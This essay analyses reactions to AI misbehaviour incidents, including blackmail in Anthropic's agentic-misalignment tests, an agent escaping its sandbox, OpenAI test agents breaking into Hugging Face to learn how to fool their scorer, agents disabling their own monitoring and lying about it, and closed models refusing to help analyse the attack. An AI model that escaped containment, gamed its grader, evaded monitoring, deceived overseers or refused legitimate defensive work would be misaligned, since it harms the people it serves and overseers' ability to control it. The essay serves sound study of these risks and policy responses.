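The most common reply was that the researchers had designed the test to produce blackmail. This was largely true, and they said so. They had revised the scenario repeatedly until two Claude models were more likely to misbehave, and deliberately made blackmail look like the only way for a model to protect its goal. News coverage also mentioned the design. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Anthropic had limited the models' choices.

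The journalist Benj Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the scenarios "highly contrived" and the behaviour "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". He combined an objection to the test with the argument that machines have no intentions. Neither requires the models to be stupid, and people would normally want to fix a design flaw.

Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, found the blackmail one of the most "entertaining" details in Anthropic's original report. He also noted the company's admission of a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A model that reads about an affair and a threat in the same few emails might connect the two because stories usually do.

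In a Hacker News discussion of *Agentic Misalignment*, the commenter bsenftner treated the stupidity of language models as a reason for caution, calling them "idiot savants" and concluding that nobody should let them work autonomously. *Gone Rogue?*, a piece by the research firm Forrester on the shutdown tests, describes the models as lacking intent or morality, but calls the true story "perhaps more troubling" than the headlines because companies are giving powerful tools vague goals.

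None of these critics argued that the models were too stupid to be dangerous. That may be because it is hard to call a model stupid when it infers an affair from an email about a lost tie and works out whom to threaten before a deadline. Or people who held that view may have seen no reason to write about it.

The objection about test design is a good one, because the scenario encouraged blackmail. But "forced" is too strong a word, since the models could have done nothing. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, including accepting its replacement and asking Kyle for a conversation, and then chose blackmail. Models also differed in how often they blackmailed him. Llama 4 Maverick read the same emails as the others and never did, although it did in 12% of trials after a small addition to the prompt.

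*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the tests by arguing that they show dangerous behaviour can occur under specific conditions. This is right, but the essay overstates the results by giving every model a rate above 80%. In the main version, only seven of the 16 models reached 80%, and four were at 15% or lower.

It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenario was real. In another 500 trials, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before doing anything else. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in real use. Opus 4 said it was in a test in 65% of trials, said the situation was real in 21%, and gave no verdict in the rest. Its overall blackmail rate must therefore have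 been between 16% and 30%, compared with at least 86% without that instruction. This is somewhat reassuring, because asking the model to think about its situation seems to have reduced blackmail.

Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the study. It later trained the blackmail out of its models, according to *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), a second-hand account of the company's work. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reportedly had a blackmail rate of 0% on the test, after training that gave examples of good behaviour and explained the principles behind it.

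The account attributes the improvement to training, though a defender of step 2 could point out that these newer models were also more intelligent. A score of zero on a famous test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and Opus 4 had already behaved much better when it said it was in a test.

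### Skilled attacks that drew little response

Sydney's threats were clumsy, and the blackmail happened in a simulation. If people did nothing mainly because they doubted AI's abilities, they should have reacted more strongly when AI did real damage skilfully. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several such incidents.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month, and the US government's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

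Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The security company Dragos found that Claude had also been the main technical tool in a breach of a city water utility. Dragos reported that Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to attack them. The essay calls the government breaches "wildly under-reported".

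People directed both campaigns, so these were mainly cases of misuse, although Claude's attention to the water utility's equipment went beyond what the attackers had planned. Few people called the models stupid after AI had done most of the work of a successful break-in.

The third case was closer to Sydney because it involved a model's own conduct. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its closed environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages. This took much more skill than insulting a reporter, but it was reported deep inside a 244-page system card and drew little reaction. The discovery of JadePuffer on July 1 also drew little reaction. The security company Sysdig described it as the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from beginning to end, but according to the essay, the news reached only a few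 specialist outlets.

### Stupidity, obscurity or something else

GTG-1002 is the most useful of these cases for testing explanations of inaction. It was famous, real and skilful, but still led to little policy. Capability denial can't explain that, so people must sometimes fail to act for other reasons. Capability denial may still have played a part in the response to Sydney.

Some of the inaction occurred because officials hadn't heard of the incidents. That may be enough to explain the lack of response to the Mexican breaches, JadePuffer and the Mythos escape, but it doesn't explain the lack of response to GTG-1002 or Sydney, which were both widely reported.

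*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the response to an incident depends partly on whether an organisation with authority stresses its importance. The details of the Mexican breaches came from little-known security companies, and Anthropic never published a dedicated alert about them. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic did publish a dedicated alert about GTG-1002 and the response was still weak. The essay suggests this was because Claude still needed a human operator and the public could not see the damage.

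The presence of a human culprit may also affect the response. When a foreign state's hackers break into a computer, governments already have familiar responses, such as blaming the state and tightening security. Officials might therefore see no need for a new policy on AI, however impressed they were by the tool. The Mythos escape involved no foreign hacker, but it was also obscure, so it can't show whether the absence of a culprit would have changed the response.

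Sydney and the GTG-1002 hacking campaign are the closest to a fair comparison. Both were famous and neither led to much policy, even though Sydney was clumsy and GTG-1002 was skilled. That is some evidence against the idea that denial of AI's capabilities was decisive. But the two incidents were almost three years apart and differed in many other ways, including that Sydney only talked, while the hackers broke into real systems.

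Inaction may also need less explanation than it seems to, because governments rarely pass laws within months of a single event. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials risk locking in measures that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. An official who waits to avoid locking in the wrong measures may still believe that AI is very capable.

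## How people responded to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was famous and skilful, and nobody had told the AI systems to do it. By contrast, Sydney was famous but clumsy, human hackers directed the GTG-1002 campaign, and few people heard about the Mythos escape. The break-in is therefore a good case for studying how people dismiss an incident when they can't easily call the machine stupid.

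In the second week of July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. It didn't yet know whose agent this was, but *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that the attack was sophisticated enough for the company to suspect a leading AI developer. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

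### What later reports changed

The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, published an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and could remove confidential details, though METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

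Reports in July had described one or two models. The investigators later found that about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents responsible were runs of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The motive also turned out to be different. Within hours of making contact with each other, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any question in the test, so they had no need to steal answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had arrived at each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their methods, and the attack gained them nothing.

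Later reports made OpenAI's conduct look worse than it had in July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the company didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

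### Hardly anyone called it stupid

Klonick, a law professor, describes three responses in the first week. Some people admired the models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". Others agreed that the models were very capable but found this frightening. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed calls for an international ban on developing it. The rest, including many security specialists, thought the event revealed more about the people who had failed to contain the models than about the models themselves.

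Newton faced a more hostile audience on the social network Bluesky, where many people replied with scorn when he posted about notes that an OpenAI agent had left, apparently for its successors. In Platformer, he describes three kinds of dismissal: that the attack was a marketing stunt, that software has no agency, and that the models were only reflecting their training data. None of these is the claim that the models were too stupid to be dangerous, though people who wanted to dismiss the event would be likely to make it if it were plausible.

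The remark that came closest to step 3 was about some later OpenAI incidents, and Higgins quotes it. A user of X compared the agents to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that hunt for security flaws, and pointed out that botnets have existed for decades. The user was denying that the agents had done anything new or impressive, but also accused a big corporation of deflecting responsibility, which is very different from saying that no response is needed.

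As in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a skilled act like the break-in nearly rules out a weak system, and the blunders that come with it do little to change that. By the end of August, a determined defender of capability denial could have cited several such blunders. Hundreds of agents had attacked a company for no benefit because they had misunderstood how their test was scored. OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

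The people who publicly dismissed this incident mostly did so for reasons other than the agents' supposed lack of intelligence. But Klonick and Newton each chose reactions that suited an argument, and Bluesky users are not representative of the public. Other people may have thought the agents stupid without posting about it. It is also impossible to tell whether anyone who used to argue that AI was too unintelligent to be dangerous switched to a different argument in July.

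### "Basically a marketing pitch"

The claim that OpenAI staged the attack contradicts step 1. One person who replied to Newton called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models" and pointed out that OpenAI depends on investors. Newton answered that the company had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for several days, and now had law enforcement involved. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but these facts don't depend on his word.

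Scott Alexander also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, that a company is unlikely to invent an incident that delays its own products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company paused training after the incident. Alexander said he would have to retract the argument if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computers anyway. The consequences for OpenAI had grown by November, when it was facing a lawsuit from the state of California, which wants it to give up profits.

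Klonick does not think OpenAI arranged the attack, but she noted that its announcement described models capable and persistent enough to escape, when it might have described a badly built test environment. She calls this *criti-hype*, the technology historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises the product while warning against it. She also noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

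This fairly describes how the announcement worked, but it doesn't show that the announcement was wrong. If a model really can break into a well-known company, an honest report of the break-in will also impress investors. The August report was harder to read as an advertisement, because it described the warnings OpenAI had missed and how its training may have encouraged the behaviour.

Like OpenAI, Hugging Face had an interest in how the break-in was described, because it promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its staff had asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but these refused because their safeguards misclassified the request as hacking, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Delangue then shared posts that praised the Chinese model for its "heroic stand". Alexander pointed out that the model had only gone through the records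 after the attack had succeeded, and had not identified the culprit. Within days Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Newton regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

### No agency, and too much science fiction

People who say that software has no agency accept that the break-in happened but dispute how it is described. "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action," one of them told Newton. Newton replied that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them.

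The records also make the claim about prompts hard to defend. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One agent wrote, accurately, that "we've diverged". Even people who object to the word "intent" need some way to describe conduct that departed so far from the prompt.

The argument about training data is that the models had read a lot of stories about hackers and were acting them out. Newton thought this might be partly true but said it should make people more worried, because it would mean that stories about dangerous AI can help bring it about. Knowing where a habit came from is useful for getting rid of it, but the origin has little to do with whether the habit is dangerous.

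OpenAI found a more direct cause in its own training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system that were off limits, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was told to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and got a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent doubted whether this was allowed. This behavior looks more like reward hacking than an imitation of science fiction.

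People can object to the word "rogue" and still take the danger seriously. Moody, who rejects the word in Techdirt, describes two other serious incidents in the same article. In one, an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to persuade the project's volunteers to accept it. In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to share work on their tasks, and impersonated one of its administrators. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months without disclosing it.

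### The open door

Many security specialists blamed OpenAI's precautions. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research said that what one person calls a model escaping its sandbox, another would call an admission that somebody built the sandbox wrong. Klonick concluded that the models got out because "someone left the door open", and that Congress should regulate how companies contain their models.

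OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had deliberately switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities, but it had also failed to run its usual monitoring of their written reasoning during these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also built a new test of how often models attack the systems around them, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT. The models' abilities were presumably the same in both conditions, so most of the difference was in their propensity to attack.

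Some of the criticism went too far. Beth Barnes of METR argued that OpenAI deserved credit for testing models that don't refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise nobody would know what the models could do, and because a company that runs these tests takes a risk on behalf of everyone else. OpenAI also says it had tested the environment and that the agents got out by using flaws nobody had known about, so "left the door open" isn't quite right.

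Even if OpenAI was as careless as its critics say, that doesn't explain why some agents joined the attack and others refused. Of the agents that found the messages, one called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. One stopped because the target had nothing to do with its task, then resumed when a different agent told it to go ahead. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board didn't join the attack, though some of them may have stopped running before it began.

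Higgins takes the carelessness view further than most, writing in October that the agents had not really been "hacking" or "cheating", because OpenAI had not properly restricted them. Higgins also suggested that the agents were coordinating as instructed, and that either OpenAI had permitted them to reach Hugging Face or its guardrails were badly designed. The guardrails were clearly badly designed, as OpenAI admits. But METR found that OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, so they were not coordinating as instructed.

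It is less clear what the agents had been told about hacking, because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI has not published their exact instructions. Alexander points out that they were asked for solutions by "the intended method", which would rule out breaking into another company's servers even without mentioning it. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. o3 had behaved similarly in METR's earlier tests.

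Higgins is more convincing about the limits of the evidence. METR's investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation, so they could not determine how much each was to blame. Higgins also objects to descriptions of the agents as an emergent "society" or a series of "civilizations", and these were exaggerated. The agents divided up work and argued about tactics, but they also got confused and obstructed one another.

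OpenAI's carelessness is probably only part of the explanation, because other organisations had similar problems. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and the British institute had its own incident. They may all have been careless, but it is more likely that the containment methods everyone was using had become too weak for the models. That would make the models' abilities part of the cause, along with people's decisions.

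Some of the people most worried about AI also claimed too much. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris rejected the argument that the incident proved current alignment methods don't work, because he suspected that OpenAI had never applied them to some of the models involved. He was guessing, but the hundredfold drop that OpenAI later reported suggests that his caution was sensible. The incident shows how very capable models can behave without the usual protections, but not how often they would behave that way with those protections in place.

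The carelessness view is therefore compatible with taking the models seriously, and it comes with demands for action. Klonick's include compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for companies' internal tests. She argues that none of this requires believing that AI is about to go rogue. But an engineer following her advice would still have to decide how strong the containment should be, which depends on the model being contained.

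### Does mild harm reassure?

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Sabin. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but nobody died. In Alexander's reading, the economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from this, reasoning that the danger people had warned about had finally arrived and had turned out not to be so terrible.

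Alexander replied that a patient diagnosed with early cancer shouldn't relax just because the first symptom is a slight cough, and a town in a hurricane's path shouldn't relax just because the first cloud brings only light rain. In each case people learn that the danger is real and that its first instance was mild. He thought the first lesson matters much more, because people already know from other evidence how bad cancer and hurricanes get and how much damage hacking can do.

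Cowen is partly right, because a mild first case should lower anyone's estimate of how harmful a typical case will be. But it should also raise their estimate of how likely further cases are, and the overall danger can rise as a result. Suppose, as an invented example, that in June someone saw a 10% chance that AI agents would attack outside companies unprompted. Having no idea what share of such attacks would be serious, they took one half as a neutral guess, which made the chance of a serious attack 5%. After a single mild attack, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession lowers that share to a third. If another attack is certain to follow, the chance that it will be serious is therefore 33%, more than six times the original estimate.

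The harm was mild because the agents had narrow aims. They had gained full control of at least one server at Hugging Face and could probably have done far more damage, but they were looking for information about a test. This differs from the reassurance in step 4, which depends on the systems being unable to do much. People who take comfort from the mild harm are relying on the next group of agents having equally narrow aims.

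The argument from mild harm reaches step 5 without using steps 2 and 3. It resembles the near-miss reasoning that Dillon and Tinsley found among NASA staff.

### Medicare and other disclosures

OpenAI disclosed more incidents in the autumn as it searched its records. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Some involved government websites in Australia and the United States. Higgins quotes a New York Times report that researchers had given the agents fairly ordinary jobs collecting data, and that the agents turned to hacking when they had trouble getting it.

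These cases pose a problem for two of the arguments about Hugging Face. Collecting public data doesn't require breaking into anything, so critics can't say, as they could of the July attack, that OpenAI had asked its models to hack and could hardly complain when they hacked the wrong target. Higgins thought the new cases showed that OpenAI should have forbidden hacking in its instructions. This would be a sensible precaution, but a person hired to collect public data doesn't normally need to be told not to break in to get it.

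The best-known case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in November. He thus rejected step 5 even though he accepted that the agent had done little harm. The late notification gave him another reason to object, unrelated to the agent's intelligence.

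In October OpenAI also described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

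Over-persistence is a reasonable hypothesis, and it resembles the innocent explanation of the shutdown experiments. But an agent with a "benign" motive can still behave dangerously. In August OpenAI had listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face attack, alongside reward hacking, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task is likely to look for increasingly drastic ways to complete it. Persistence also doesn't explain the false denial very well, unless the agent lied so that it could continue.

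Higgins quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators might consider problematic. That total should be read with care, because some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave.

### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed its next model, Astra. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Newton noted that OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to halt further development of any model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability until it had suitable safeguards, and some safety experts thought this one had reached that level.

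The pause was partial, and some of it was short. By 26 August some work was slowly resuming under stricter monitoring, although OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. GPT-6 Astra was setting records in mathematics in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. OpenAI would have had no reason to pause if it had thought its models were incompetent, but competition with other companies gave it a strong reason to keep the pause short.

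Soon after the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman had not signed when Alexander wrote about the letter in Astral Codex Ten, but OpenAI appeared to endorse it. The letter didn't commit any company to slowing down. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, thought its main purpose was to establish that each company might be willing to stop if the others did.

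The idea gained support from industry leaders. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry must slow down, Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The government effort that the letter had asked for seemed less likely. A few days later, members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and the break-in had evidently not been one for Congress.

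### What governments did

State officials took the strongest action. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, including notes that an agent had left about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Alabama opened an investigation on 24 August and subpoenaed the company. California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, also subpoenaed OpenAI, then sued it on 16 November.

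California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes close to reversing the argument that misbehaving AI is too unintelligent to be dangerous, because it treats failures to follow instructions as part of the danger. According to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of developing "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law and wants a court to order the company to change them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

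Members of Congress responded mostly by asking questions. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters to the two companies in August and called for hearings. Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. But they were in the minority and could not summon the companies' chief executives without the support of the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation of OpenAI with 16 more questions, with answers due by 1 October. He called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

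The main bill prompted by the incident was the AI Kill Switch Act. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

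The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. His party will control the House from January and has elected him to its fourth-ranking post there. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, pointed to Congress's other unfinished business, including a budget. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal AI rules should override state laws, which is a dispute about who should regulate AI rather than whether anyone should. The argument that misbehaving AI is too unintelligent to be dangerous therefore doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

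Klonick had argued in July that a kill switch was the wrong remedy, because it addresses an overly powerful machine when the immediate problem was a company that had disabled its safeguards. She also pointed out that most existing and proposed rules don't cover the models that companies use internally. The bill has the same gap, and it would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a structured test, and most of the agents responsible were runs of a model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

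## How common the argument is in policy and public debate

Measuring how common the argument is would require counting it in a sample of statements chosen without regard to their content, and published reactions to particular incidents are not such a sample. Several research teams have counted or mapped what politicians, reporters and experts say about AI. Their work shows which arguments come up often, but none of them counted this one, so any percentage would be a guess.

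### How a fair count would work

Researchers would take a random sample of public statements about AI misbehaviour from hearings, newspapers and social media, and give each statement one of four codes:

- the full argument, if the speaker concludes that the system is unintelligent and therefore harmless
- the first inference only, if the speaker concludes that the system is unintelligent and stops there
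- a neighbouring argument, if the speaker calls the event marketing, denies that machines have intentions, or blames the operators or the test
- none of these.

They would also have to distinguish people who hold the view from opponents who attribute it to them. The remark Brennan reports hearing, about AIs being "really bad at things", is an attribution. So is a complaint by Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. The essay *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes him as saying, "Many in the industry say, Blah. That's not real." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) Beyer added that he didn't want to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously. His complaint is some evidence that such people exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

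Unstated premises make the argument harder to count. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed how podcast guests reasoned about AI and found that 76% of their conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker had left out. For example, someone who jokes that a chatbot can't count letters may or may not think it harmless. Counting only explicit statements would miss some real cases, while counting implied ones too would attribute the argument to some people who weren't making it, so a fair study would report both totals.

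Small coding errors can also make a rare argument look much more common than it is. Suppose that 1% of statements make the full argument, and that a coder recognises 90% of those but also applies the code to 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 statements, the coder would mark 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, and would report a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Somebody would therefore need to check the marked statements by hand, especially if a language model did the coding. Even if a random sample of 300 statements contained no examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

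### What researchers have counted

The study by Koçak and colleagues comes closest to such a count. Its latest version covers 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers sorted the optimistic reasoning into 38 arguments. The table shows the ones most relevant to capability denial.

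| Optimistic argument | Speakers | Relation to capability denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | Doubts AI's abilities, but not because of misbehaviour |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 | Close to the argument about intentions |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks drives such as self-preservation | 5 | Close to the argument about intentions |
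| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals | 4 | Close to step 2 |
| An AI able to cure cancer would not misread its goal and kill everyone | 1 | Close to step 2 |
| AI is too fragile to survive without people, so it can't wipe them out | 1 | Close to step 4 |

None of the 38 arguments contains the full inference from misbehaviour to stupidity to harmlessness. Even the speakers closest to step 2 reasoned in the other direction, starting from a very intelligent future system and concluding that it would behave well.

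Three speakers on the pessimistic side drew the opposite lesson from AI's failures. They pointed out that current systems already fail through accidents and misalignment, and argued that the damage will grow as the systems become more capable. Six others complained that complacency or denial was delaying safety work, and a careless count could record their complaints as examples of denial.

The guests also disagreed less about facts than about causes and forecasts. When the researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic chains, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and 19% concerned current or past facts. If optimism rested mainly on thinking today's AI is stupid, more of the disagreements should have been about facts.

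This is useful evidence about people who discuss AI at length, but one host chose the guests, and most of them were not responding to an incident. Sorting many chains into 38 arguments could also have hidden a rare one. Even if the 87 optimistic conclusions had been a random sample and none had involved capability denial, the true rate could still have been above 3%.

Studies of news and social media cover far more text but reveal less about how people reason. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from 2018 to 2024, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identified is whether AI is a passive tool or something like a mind. But a person who calls AI a tool might mean that it is stupid, that it has no intentions, or that its owners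 are responsible for it, and a list of topics can't show which meaning the person intended.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted types of wording and found that warning language became much more common later in its sample. So news coverage as a whole was becoming more cautious, even if some commentators were not. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news stories by the harms they described, so it does not cover the reasons people give for dismissing a harm.

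*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses three arguments common in the popular media: that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, that the danger comes from human weakness, and that people will have many chances to intervene. The argument that misbehaving AI is too unintelligent to be dangerous is not among them. However, the three were chosen for philosophical analysis, and the paper does not count how often people make them.

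### American lawmakers

*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them. About 20 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. The report describes the scores as noisy, although spot checks found them reasonable.

A legislator who never mentions AGI may think it impossible, or may be occupied with other issues. Silence at the state level is similarly ambiguous. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research papers on how people interact with AI and related subjects. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 13% of the reports but 57% of the papers, while misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. The committees evidently paid less attention to the most extreme dangers, but the figures don't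 show that they had considered and rejected them.

Some lawmakers think AI will become extremely powerful and still oppose slowing it down. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings of a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. The three recurring ideas she found were that AI promises enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." His position on a pause was close to step 5, even though he held the opposite of step 3's view of AI's abilities. Leach was looking for dominant themes, so she may have left out an argument that came up once or twice.

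Members of Congress expressed more alarm at later hearings. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting a rogue AI army. "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress," he said, according to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a House Oversight roundtable in 2026, members raised concerns ranging from AI's role in the war with Iran to its energy use, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min.

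In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving the industry and accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. On 10 September Rozen reported for Reuters that his warning had drawn calls for new rules from lawmakers who don't often join debates about AI.

These quotations show that some members of Congress take AI's abilities seriously, but not that capability denial is rare there.

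### The White House

The Trump administration has opposed a slowdown, but mostly for reasons other than this argument. Its 2025 AI action plan identified interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and control systems as areas for investment, according to the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran. The administration would have little reason to fund this work if it thought AI was too unintelligent to need controlling.

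In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argued on Fox Business that too much regulation could make America lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By September he was playing down the danger itself, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). This suggestion resembles the marketing argument, but with a political motive instead of a commercial one.

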